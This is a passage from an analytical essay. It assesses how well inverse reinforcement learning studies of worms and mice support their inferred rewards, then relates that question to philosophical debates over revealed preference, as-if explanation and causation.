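Within a single study, the BART forecast worked for features that commuters had already traded off, such as time and money, but failed for the one feature that had the same name but meant something different in the new system. The method and the size of the change alone therefore can't explain the difference. Todd and Wolpin could predict the effect of a subsidy because families had already faced different wages, and the random forest failed worst when its training data contained only one pair of prizes. An inferred reward is therefore more likely to predict behavior after a change if the old data include variation in whatever is about to change, or if a correct formula connects the new options to the old ones.

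The animal and movement studies depend more on whether the agent responds to the change. A commuter can read a timetable and a parent can ask about a subsidy, but a walker has to try a new step rate to discover that it takes less energy. Long practice can also create habits that persist after the change. Packard and McGaugh's rats still made the old turn on Day 16, although they apparently knew where the food was. Ignorance and habit look the same on the first test, so a researcher should distinguish them before rejecting the inferred reward. If people adapt once someone has shown them the alternative, as the walkers did, they hadn't known about it. If they have experienced the alternative and still don't use it, either habit is controlling their behavior or the inferred reward is wrong. Making the outcome worthless can help distinguish these two explanations, because a habit should continue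 for a while even after the animal stops wanting the outcome.

The two successful economic predictions were also easier to get right. McFadden predicted the share of all commuters and Todd and Wolpin predicted average effects on schooling, so mistakes about individuals could cancel out. If half of the commuters valued their time more than the model assumed and half valued it less, the predicted share might still have been about right. The plus maze tests one rat at a time, which is also how a claim about what a particular animal wants has to be tested.

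## What published reward inferences in animals have tested

The maze and devaluation experiments tested two or three explanations chosen in advance. Since 2018, several groups have instead used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to search a large space of possible rewards for the one that best fits the recorded movements of worms or mice. How much their results show depends on which variables they allowed in the reward function and which other models they fitted to the same movements.

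### Worms on a temperature gradient

*C. elegans* worms that grew up at 20°C with plenty of food head for 20°C on a plate that is warmer at one end, while worms that starved at 20°C avoid that temperature. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, tracked 80 to 150 worms at a time for an hour on plates that ran from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C.

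A worm can't know where it is on the plate, so they defined its state as the temperature and how fast the temperature is changing. Their model has no separate actions. It starts from passive dynamics, p(s′|s), which describe a worm that keeps going in roughly the same direction, and charges the worm a cost for steering away from them. The best behavior is then

π(s′|s) ∝ p(s′|s) exp(v(s′))

where v is long-run value. This rules out some behavior, because the value of a state must raise its odds by the same factor wherever the worm comes from. But once the researcher has fitted v, the reward follows by algebra:

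r(s) = v(s) − log Σ p(s′|s) exp(v(s′))

Such a reward exists for every v, so this last step always produces one. If the assumed passive dynamics are wrong, the reward will be wrong too.

The fitted values showed that cold worms prefer to be warming up and warm worms prefer to be cooling down. On held-out data, this model predicted movements significantly better than one whose reward depended on temperature alone, and worms simulated from the fitted values gathered around 20°C. But both models contained a reward. In an earlier model without a reward, worms alternate between straight runs and random turns, and the temperature affects how long they run. Yamaguchi and colleagues argued that their fitted values look different from what this earlier model implies, but they didn't compare its predictions with those of their own model.

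There was also evidence from outside the worms' behavior, because earlier recordings had shown that AFD neurons respond to changes in temperature. In worms without these neurons, the fitted values no longer depended on how fast the temperature was changing. This supports the model, but less strongly than it first appears to, because AWC neurons also sense temperature changes, and worms without them behaved normally.

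The worms without AFD neurons also headed for the cold. If they had lost only their sense of warming and their reward had stayed the same, they should still have gathered near 20°C, though less efficiently. Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted new values to each group of worms, so they never made this prediction. The prediction would have been wrong, which suggests that removing the neurons changed the worms' preferred temperature or their memory of it.

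The researchers could have tested the reward on a steeper temperature gradient, where the same turn would change the temperature faster and so alter the passive dynamics. A researcher could keep the reward r, calculate a new value function v and predict where the worms go.

### Mice whose rewards change by the second

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let mice run freely for a night through a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. Thirsty mice could find water at one of the nodes. Several IRL groups have since used the recordings of these mice.

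In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022), the reward depends on the mouse's position and on how many seconds ago it entered the labyrinth. It is a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", each of which gives every node a value. With two maps, the reward at node s after t seconds is

r_t(s) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s)

The model assumes that the maps u stay the same while the weights α change slowly. For the thirsty mice, one map had a high value at the water and the other at the entrance, which the researchers call home. The water was worth more at first, and home was worth more after about six seconds. Mice that weren't thirsty and had no water port also had a home map, but their other map, which Ashwood and colleagues call the "explore" map, gave many nodes throughout the labyrinth a positive value.

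They fitted about 4,000 decisions from 200 trips, or about 20 seconds per trip. This gives the following numbers of free parameters:

| Model | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| Fixed reward for each node | 127 |
| Two goal maps and their weights | (127 + 20) × 2 = 294 |
| Policy table with four actions at each node | 127 × 3 = 381 |
| Separate reward for each node in each second | 127 × 20 = 2,540 |

Letting the reward drift adds 167 numbers to the model: 40 weights and 127 values for a second map. The weights are assumed to change slowly, so they are less flexible than their number suggests, but most of the added numbers are in the second map.

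Ashwood and colleagues' model, which let rewards change over time, predicted held-out trips much better than random choice or two IRL methods with fixed rewards. Useless parameters don't improve predictions on held-out data, so this is good evidence that the mice's choices depended on how long they had been in the labyrinth. But a policy table that changed over time might have predicted the trips just as well, so the result isn't evidence that the mice's rewards changed.

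The choice of trips also helped the model. The mice made well over a thousand trips, and Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering program to pick 200 for the thirsty group, aiming for trips with similar goals and a similar time course. They picked the held-out trips with the same program and also used them to help choose the number of goal maps.

Ashwood and colleagues attribute the falling value of water to satiation and fatigue, but a thirsty mouse is unlikely to be satisfied or tired within about six seconds. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had no reason to stay. A fixed reward for water could explain why it left, if the state included whether the port was empty. Experimenters could test this by making the route to the water much longer. A mouse whose reward depends on elapsed time would start to favor home after about six seconds, whether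 or not it had drunk, whereas a mouse that remembers whether it has emptied the port would keep going toward the water.

The model also calculates the best behavior for each second as if the current reward would last forever, which is an odd assumption about planning. In the model, a mouse that wants water now and will want to go home in five seconds ignores the coming change when it chooses a route.

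### Rewards that switch

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, model animals as switching suddenly between goals. Each goal has its own reward function, and a Markov chain gives the probability of switching at each time step. They report that this model predicted the behavior of the labyrinth mice better than Ashwood and colleagues' model did, and conclude that the animals' goals change suddenly.

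But their model differs in another way. Its reward depends on the action as well as the position, and the method chooses it so that

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)

where π is the observed policy. This is a version of the logarithm recipe, which can fit any mixed policy. A model that switched between policy tables according to the same Markov chain, without any rewards, would therefore make the same predictions. With two goals in the labyrinth, this takes 762 free probabilities and three numbers for the chain, compared with 294 for the drifting reward.

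In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, on a grid of 25 squares with five actions, their model beat Ashwood and colleagues' even when both had only one goal, so switching between goals couldn't explain the difference. They suggest that their way of solving for the reward is more accurate. But their model assigns a reward to each action in each square, which can match 100 free probabilities, whereas Ashwood and colleagues' drifting model assigns one to each square, which gives only 25 numbers. Testing whether goals change in steps would require giving both models the same reward table.

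In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let a mouse's reward depend on earlier states as well as the current one, and report that their model outperforms models without history. The labyrinth's 127 nodes give 127² = 16,129 pairs of current and previous node, but a mouse can only stay put or move to a neighboring node. Because the labyrinth branches without loops, it has 126 corridors, so only 127 + 2 × 126 = 379 pairs can occur, counting each node once for staying put and each corridor once in each direction. If each pair had its own reward under each goal, three goals would need 1,137 reward values.

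A reward that depends on the previous node can also fit a habit, such as turning left after turning right. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the mice's choices depended partly on their recent moves, in a way that helped them search the labyrinth efficiently. This model should therefore be compared with a policy table that also takes the previous node into account.

The most recent model in this series, *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026), uses a neural network to determine which goal is active. It scored −0.65 on held-out data from the labyrinth, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model. If these are natural logarithms per step, the two models assigned typical probabilities of about 52 and 48 percent to the moves the mice made. A network of the type Sheng and colleagues use has about 50,000 parameters, far more than the reward tables.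 All the rival models inferred rewards, although the same network could have switched between policy tables instead.

The held-out score may also have a problem. At each step, the network receives the mouse's position and current action, and its output determines how much weight each goal gets in explaining that action. If Sheng and colleagues calculated the held-out score this way, the network's input included the choices it was supposed to predict. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has one goal that gives right turns a probability of 90 percent and another that gives left turns the same probability. A network that receives each turn as input can always put all the weight on the matching goal, so every turn gets a probability of 90 percent, while predictions made without knowing the turn could average no better than 50 percent.

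Sheng and colleagues label the three goals "water", "home" and "explore", and point out that earlier models yielded the same goals. This agreement is weak evidence because all the models used data from the same mice. The maps they interpret also show the most probable action at each node, which a policy table would show just as well.

*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to mice hunting crickets and mice learning a labyrinth with cues. The hunting mice switched between a small set of goals, and the inferred rewards of the mice in the labyrinth changed as they learned. In both datasets, the models predicted held-out actions and generated long stretches of behavior that reproduced key features of the animals' performance. Generating behavior is a harder test than predicting one action at a time, but a good imitation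 model might pass it too.

Learning makes it especially hard to separate rewards from beliefs. Suppose a mouse always values a drink at 2, but its confidence that one arm of a labyrinth contains water rises from 10 to 90 percent. If we fit a model in which the mouse knows the labyrinth from the start, the estimated value of that arm will rise from 0.2 to 1.8.

### Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine

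*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) compared inferred rewards with dopamine measurements from the brains of mice. Other researchers had taken these measurements while the mice moved freely without any explicit reward. A program had divided the mice's behavior into short units called syllables, such as grooming or sniffing. The current syllable is the state and the next one is the action, so ten syllables give a table of 100 rewards.

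In Wu and colleagues' model, each reward varies at random and has its own distribution. The average inferred reward for each pair of syllables correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3, which means that one accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the other. The rival methods, all of which also inferred rewards, had lower correlations. Wu and colleagues also compared the shapes of the distributions, and a skewed reward distribution matched dopamine best. This part of the match is less surprising, because they chose that shape knowing that dopamine is skewed.

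The comparison is still valuable because the method didn't use the dopamine recordings to fit the rewards, so the correlation could have been zero. It also depends on which of the many equivalent rewards the method happens to return. In an invented example, an animal has two syllables, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. It gets a reward of 1 for switching syllables and 0 for repeating one, and its dopamine matches this reward perfectly. Potential-based shaping then gives other rewards that fit its behavior equally well:

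| | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B | Correlation with dopamine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Potential of 1 for B | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.60 |
| Potential of 3 for B | 0 | 3.7 | −2 | −0.3 | 0.24 |

A brain signal could therefore help to choose between rewards that behavior can't tell apart, but only if the signal carries the reward itself. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine instead carries the reward prediction error, which is how much better things turn out than the animal expected:

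r(s,a) + βV(s′) − V(s)

For a soft-optimal agent that picks its next syllable directly, this equals the logarithm reward, σ log π(a|s). The logarithm of how often each syllable follows another might then match dopamine better than any other inferred reward, although calculating it only requires counting transitions. It would be a good comparison to include.

Wu and colleagues don't claim to have recovered the one true reward. Similarly, in *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards for leaders and followers in animals that forage together, but claim only that these rewards are compatible with the behavior. They also assume that each animal correctly predicts what the others tend to do, so a follower with a wrong idea of the leader's habits would appear to have different preferences.

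### Inferring beliefs as well

Inverse rational control drops the assumption that the animal's beliefs are correct, but still assumes that the animal acts sensibly given those beliefs. As Ashwood and colleagues describe it, Kwon and colleagues (2020) inferred both an animal's subjective reward and the parameters that govern how its beliefs change, in a setting where it can't observe everything that matters.

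This is more realistic, but a change in the assumed beliefs can offset a change in the assumed rewards. Suppose a rat can make an effort to check a box that refills with food at random. If the rat believes the box refills at a rate of h per second, its confidence that there is food after t seconds is 1 − exp(−ht). It checks as soon as this confidence, multiplied by the value of the food, equals the effort of checking.

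A rat that waits ten seconds before checking a box for food may believe that the box takes 14 seconds to refill on average and weigh the effort of checking at half the value of the food. Or it may believe that refilling takes 45 seconds on average and weigh the effort at only a fifth of the food's value. Both explanations fit the ten-second wait perfectly, but they predict different behavior if the experimenter halves the value of the food. Under the first explanation, the rat stops checking because even a full box is now worth no more than the effort, while under the second it waits 23 seconds. Researchers could therefore separate beliefs from rewards by changing the amount of food, as long as the rat notices the change and its beliefs about refilling stay the same.

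Another way to check a method is to use it on people whose goal is known. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* did this for two possible objectives in a task that can be performed in several ways. The researchers simulated both objectives to find out how the resulting movements would differ. They then told human participants which objective to use and checked that they could recognize it from the participants' movements, before applying the method to monkeys. This is a stronger check than a recovery test on simulated behavior because people have real muscles and real noise, but it can't detect a monkey that uses a third objective.

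### The pattern across studies

The table summarizes the main studies of worms and mice. A dash means that the study's abstract mentions nothing of the kind.

| Study | What the reward could depend on | Assumed beliefs and noise | Rivals | Prediction | Evidence from outside the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Temperature and how fast it changes | Senses both; drifts at random and pays a cost for steering | Reward for temperature alone; shuffled data | Held-out, same gradients | Neurons that sense temperature changes |
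| Ashwood and colleagues | Node and time since entering | Knows the labyrinth; soft-optimal | Random choice; fixed rewards | Held-out, same labyrinth | Thirst and the location of the water |
| Zhu and colleagues | Node, action and current goal | Knows the labyrinth; better actions more likely | Drifting reward | Held-out, same labyrinth | – |
| Ke and colleagues | Current and earlier nodes, current goal | – | Models without history | Held-out in Sheng and colleagues' comparison | – |
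| Sheng and colleagues | Node, action and current goal | Knows the labyrinth; better actions more likely | Fixed and switching rewards | Held-out, same labyrinth | – |
| Wu and colleagues | Current and next syllable, plus chance | Avoids risk; varies its choices | Other reward models | Compared with dopamine instead | Dopamine |
| Jha and colleagues | Goals that switch or change with learning | – | – | Held-out actions and generated behavior | – |

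In the labyrinth studies, each new model let the reward depend on more things, and its reported predictions were better than those of the model before it. The earlier models therefore left out something that helps predict behavior, such as the time since the mouse entered or where it had just been. But the comparisons were mostly with other reward models, so they don't show that the missing part was a reward.

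Rosenberg and colleagues had already offered a benchmark. Their best models for predicting the mice's choices left about 1.24 bits of uncertainty per decision, compared with 1.58 bits for choosing at random between three directions. The later scores aren't directly comparable because the studies used different selections of the mice's moves, but researchers could easily run a history-based model without rewards on their own selection.

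At best, the studies in the table used a fitted reward to predict held-out data. None tested one in a changed environment, though other published studies may have.

The labyrinth would be a good place to try it. Experimenters could open a passage between two branches, let the mice explore it and then record their trips to the water. A model whose goal maps assign value to water and home predicts that the mice will use the passage whenever it shortens the trip. A model with a separate reward for every action at every node has no reward for entering the new passage, so it makes no prediction until someone adds that reward.

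## What kind of explanation a reward can give

Suppose a model with rewards for water and home predicted that thirsty mice would use a new passage between two branches of the labyrinth whenever it shortened the trip to water. If experimenters opened the passage and the mice behaved as predicted, researchers could still disagree about what the reward explains.

On one reading, the reward is a compact summary of the mice's choices. Jarrett and colleagues take roughly this view of the quantities they infer, describing their method as projecting behavior onto a space of simple, meaningful descriptions. The researcher chooses which quantities a description may use, and the method searches for values that reproduce the behavior.

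On another reading, the mice behave as if they were maximizing the reward, and the model is good if it predicts their behavior well. The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic defense of this view in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He suggested that leaves grow on a tree as if each leaf sought the most sunlight, knew the laws of physics and could move instantly to any free position. No leaf does any of this, but the hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves are denser where there is more sun.

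Friedman's example also shows a weakness of the as-if reading. If someone shaded one side of the tree, leaves that could move would switch sides at once, but real leaves stay where they are and the tree slowly grows new ones elsewhere. To know in advance which as-if predictions to trust, we need to know something about how leaves grow.

On the third reading, the reward describes a real state of the mouse that causes its choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend this view for preferences. They compare preferences to electrons, which physicists treat as real even though nobody can see them. They use "behaviourism" to mean the opposite view, that preferences only redescribe behavior.

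### The dispute over preferences in economics

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson showed how to model consumers without mentioning what goes on in their heads. In his model, someone who buys bundle B when they could have bought C should not buy C on another day when they could have bought B. Economists who build on this work say that choices reveal preferences, and many of them use "preference" to mean only a consistent pattern of choice.

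If so, it's hard to see how a preference could explain a choice. Ken Binmore, who defends revealed preference, accepts that it can't. According to Vredenburgh's *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023), he uses the term "Causal Utility Fallacy" for the idea that people choose an option because it has a higher utility. In his view, we assign the option a higher utility because people choose it.

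The logarithm reward equals σ log π(a|s), so it is higher for right turns only because the mouse turns right more often. Using this reward to explain why the mouse turns right is therefore circular.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the charge of circularity with a different view of explanation, on which we explain facts by deriving many of them from a few patterns. The logarithm reward still explains nothing by this standard, because it is as long as the policy it restates. A reward for food would explain something if we could derive a rat's turns in three mazes from that one number.

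The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that economists' own practice commits them to mental preferences. In his view, a preference is a person's ranking of the options by everything that matters to them, and it produces a choice only together with beliefs. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) illustrates this with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado. An economist who looked only at the choice would conclude that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful, and would mispredict what Sam eats next. Hausman adds that people also have preferences among things they can't choose, as when a voter cares who wins an election but chooses only how to vote.

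Rewards in IRL have the same structure. The rat chooses a turn, and the researcher infers how much it values the arm at the end, using an assumption about where the rat thinks the turn leads.

Johanna Thoma defends revealed preference against this argument in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). Thoma accepts that economists need to know what people believe, but only to describe their options. Sam, for example, chose "a spoonful of what seems to be avocado". With options described this way, a preference can still be just a pattern of choice. According to Beck, Thoma would include in the description any feature that changes what the person chooses when they believe it is present. Beck objects that these are exactly the features the person cares about, so the economist is still using information about motives. The same objection applies to an IRL researcher who adds hunger to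 the state because it changes which way the mouse turns.

Thoma also argues against the mentalist in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. She considers a woman who drinks coffee on most mornings because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to keep calm. To describe her choices by one consistent ranking, an economist has to rank "coffee with no meeting ahead", "tea before a meeting" and so on. Thoma doubts that people have such detailed rankings in their heads, since on an ordinary morning this woman just wants coffee.

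Beck replies that a preference could be whatever process makes her choose coffee on some days and tea on others, and need not be a conscious ranking. He imagines an economist who sees her only on days without meetings and concludes that she always prefers coffee. That conclusion perfectly summarizes the recorded choices, but it misdescribes the process behind them because it rules out a process that responds to meetings.

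In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends that economists first ascribe whatever preferences best capture the choices they observe, then ask which mental states explain the pattern. She expects these states to be simpler and more partial than the preferences, such as a liking for one feature of a product. This is good advice for IRL because the inferred reward still needs a psychological explanation, so a researcher who stops after the first step has not yet found out what the animal wants.

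### When behavior alone is enough

Vredenburgh argues that a pattern of choice can be a cause, at least of what happens in a large group. She relies on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which one thing causes another if changing the first alone would change the second.

Her example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two groups live on a grid. Each resident stays if the share of neighbors from their own group meets a threshold, and otherwise moves to the nearest free place that meets it. At a threshold of 40 percent, a resident with eight neighbors needs at least four from their own group to stay. If the groups are about the same size and share one threshold, the grid becomes segregated when the threshold is above a third and stays mixed when it is below.

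Changing the threshold changes the outcome, so on Woodward's account the threshold is a cause of segregation. It doesn't matter why people have it. Some residents may be racist, while others may enjoy a mixed neighborhood as long as they aren't greatly outnumbered. Vredenburgh argues that the behavioral rule is the better explanation here because it covers all these cases.

She also thinks behavior can be enough when the surroundings leave little choice. The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon described an ant whose path home across a beach is very complicated, mostly because the beach itself is complicated. Similarly, the walls of a labyrinth account for most of the shape of a mouse's path, whatever the mouse wants.

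By Vredenburgh's argument, McFadden's weights for time and money could explain how many commuters took the train without describing anyone's state of mind. But she concedes that psychological explanations often do better for a single person's choice, since they can also cover new options, so her argument gives less support to a claim about what one rat wants.

Francesco Guala, another philosopher of economics, rejects both sides. He thinks preferences are dispositions to choose, which depend on beliefs and can have many different physical causes. A rat and a person could then both prefer food to an empty maze arm, though quite different processes produce their choices.

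### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett tried to find a position between the real-state and as-if readings. He proposed that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item. The description may be imperfect, as long as the description and a list of its errors are together still shorter than the full list.

For example, suppose a mouse makes 50 turns at each of 20 junctions and turns toward the same place 73 percent of the time. Listing all 1,000 turns as left or right takes 1,000 bits. Naming the place and the percentage, then recording which turns were exceptions, takes about 850 bits. Using a separate percentage for each junction instead takes about 880.

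Both descriptions are shorter than the list, so both capture a real pattern, and the one with a goal captures it more efficiently. If the mouse had turned at random, neither would have been shorter. Researchers can therefore be right or wrong about whether an animal's behavior has a goal-like pattern, even if nothing in its brain looks like a reward function.

Dennett accepts that two descriptions may do equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them. In a single maze, "food is worth 1" and "turning right is worth 1" are equally short and accurate descriptions of the rat's behavior. A realist would insist that at most one is true of the rat. Dennett can accept that more behavior could still break the tie, because the pattern also includes which way the rat turns when it starts from the opposite side.

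### Optimal behavior and its causes

Psychologists and neuroscientists have had a similar debate about rational explanations. David Danks argued in *Rational Analyses, Instrumentalism, and Implementations* (2008) that a behavior's optimality explains it only if the behavior occurs because it is optimal. This requires some process, such as learning or selection, that would have produced a different behavior if a different one had been best.

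Selinger's walkers met this condition fairly well. When a brace changed which step rate used the least energy, they moved toward the new rate, though most had to experience it first. But a reward can help form a habit and later stop controlling it. In de Rugy's experiment, people kept using wrist muscles that no longer helped. Minimizing effort may explain how they acquired this pattern years earlier, but it doesn't explain why they kept it during the experiment.

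In *Bayes in the Brain* (2012), Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès defended an as-if reading of Bayesian models of perception, on which the models were useful for predicting and organizing what people do in experiments but did not yet describe mechanisms. In Mangalam's summary, this makes it risky to infer a Bayesian brain from Bayesian behavior. Colombo and Seriès allowed that this could change if the models also made successful predictions about neural mechanisms. Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine is a step in this direction for IRL.

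The as-if reading still doesn't permit every model. A computer can easily plan a route through a maze of a hundred squares, but if 30 of those squares may or may not still contain food, the animal has to keep track of more than a billion combinations. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through many food sites. A modeler may reply that the animal only behaves as if it had found the best route.

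Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2018) examined five interpretations of this reply in *Rational Analysis, Intractability, and the Prospects of "As If"-Explanations* and concluded that none of them solves the problem. Whatever process the animal uses must produce the behavior in the time available. If no feasible process could do that across all the situations the model covers, the animal can't be behaving as the model claims. Calling the behavior approximately optimal doesn't automatically help, because for some problems even a good approximation is too hard to compute. The modeler has to limit the claim to easier problems or name a simpler procedure.

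### Explaining without tracing causes

Some philosophers think optimality can explain behavior without a description of the process that produced it. Elliott Sober's example in *Equilibrium Explanation* (1983) is the ratio of males to females, which is close to even in many species. Suppose 100 males and 200 females have 400 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so males average four offspring and females two. Parents who produce more sons therefore have more grandchildren, and males become more common until the advantage disappears. If females are rarer, parents who produce more daughters have the advantage, and females become more common until it disappears.

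The population therefore ends up near an even ratio from almost any starting point. This explains the ratio without tracing the births and deaths that led to it. Collin Rice went further in *Moving Beyond Causes* (2015), arguing that many optimality models don't give causal explanations. These models show how the best outcome depends on constraints and trade-offs. In Parker's model of dung flies, for example, the best mating time depends on how quickly the gains fall off and how long it takes to find another female.

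One objection is that this dependence looks causal by Woodward's standard. If females become harder to find and males then mate for longer, search time is a cause of mating time, even if the model omits every step between them. Rice may therefore be giving a causal explanation with few details.

Either way, such an explanation applies only where some process leads to the optimum. It also explains a mouse's route by the benefit of reaching water, and that benefit is compatible with many different states inside the mouse.

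### Changing the reward itself

Woodward's account suggests an experiment for deciding whether an inferred reward describes a cause. The researcher changes what the outcome is worth to the animal, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether behavior changes as the model predicts. Woodward doesn't require that anyone be able to make such a change. For example, the moon's position causes the tides, though nobody can move the moon. But experimenters can change what food is worth to an animal, using outcome devaluation.

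Moving the rat or opening a passage doesn't test this, because neither changes the reward. A successful prediction in these cases supports the as-if reading and makes the pattern more useful, but other processes could have produced the same behavior.

| Evidence | What it supports if the prediction succeeds |
|---|---|
| Held-out choices in the same maze | The reward is a good summary |
| Choices after a change in layout or costs | The animal behaves as if it had this reward, at least under such changes |
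| Choices after a change in what the outcome is worth | The value of the outcome is a cause of the choices |
| A brain signal that matches the reward | Something in the brain may carry the value |
| Choices after a change to that signal alone | The signal is a cause of the choices |

An inferred reward can summarize behavior accurately without causing it. In an invented example, a lamp always hangs over the arm of a maze that contains food. A rat turns toward the lamp out of habit on 73 percent of runs, and would do so whatever the food was worth. A researcher who hasn't thought of the lamp infers from these runs that food is worth 1.

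| Test | Right turns predicted by the food reward | Right turns the rat makes |
|---|---|---|
| Original maze | 73% | 73% |
| Rat starts from the opposite side | 27% | 27% |
| Food and lamp move to the other arm | 27% | 27% |
| Original maze, after the food has lost its value | 50% | 73% |

The reward perfectly summarizes the rat's behavior in the original maze and correctly predicts its behavior in two changed ones. Its predictions fail only when the researcher makes the food worthless to the rat. The researcher should run this test without food, as in Dickinson and Adams's experiment, then offer the rat some food in the maze and check that it refuses. This would rule out the possibility that the rat still liked the food.

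The researcher could now propose that the rat values lit arms at 1, which fits all four rows. This new causal hypothesis needs its own test. For example, they could pair the lamp with something unpleasant outside the maze and see whether the rat still turns toward the lit arm.

If the rat had instead turned right on only half of the runs after the food lost its value, the researcher could conclude that the food's value had been affecting the rat's choices. But the result would not show that the rat stores a number for each arm or calculates long-run values. Vredenburgh makes a similar point about a car's gas pedal. The pedal's position is a cause of the car's speed, but a good explanation of why the car moves would also describe the engine.
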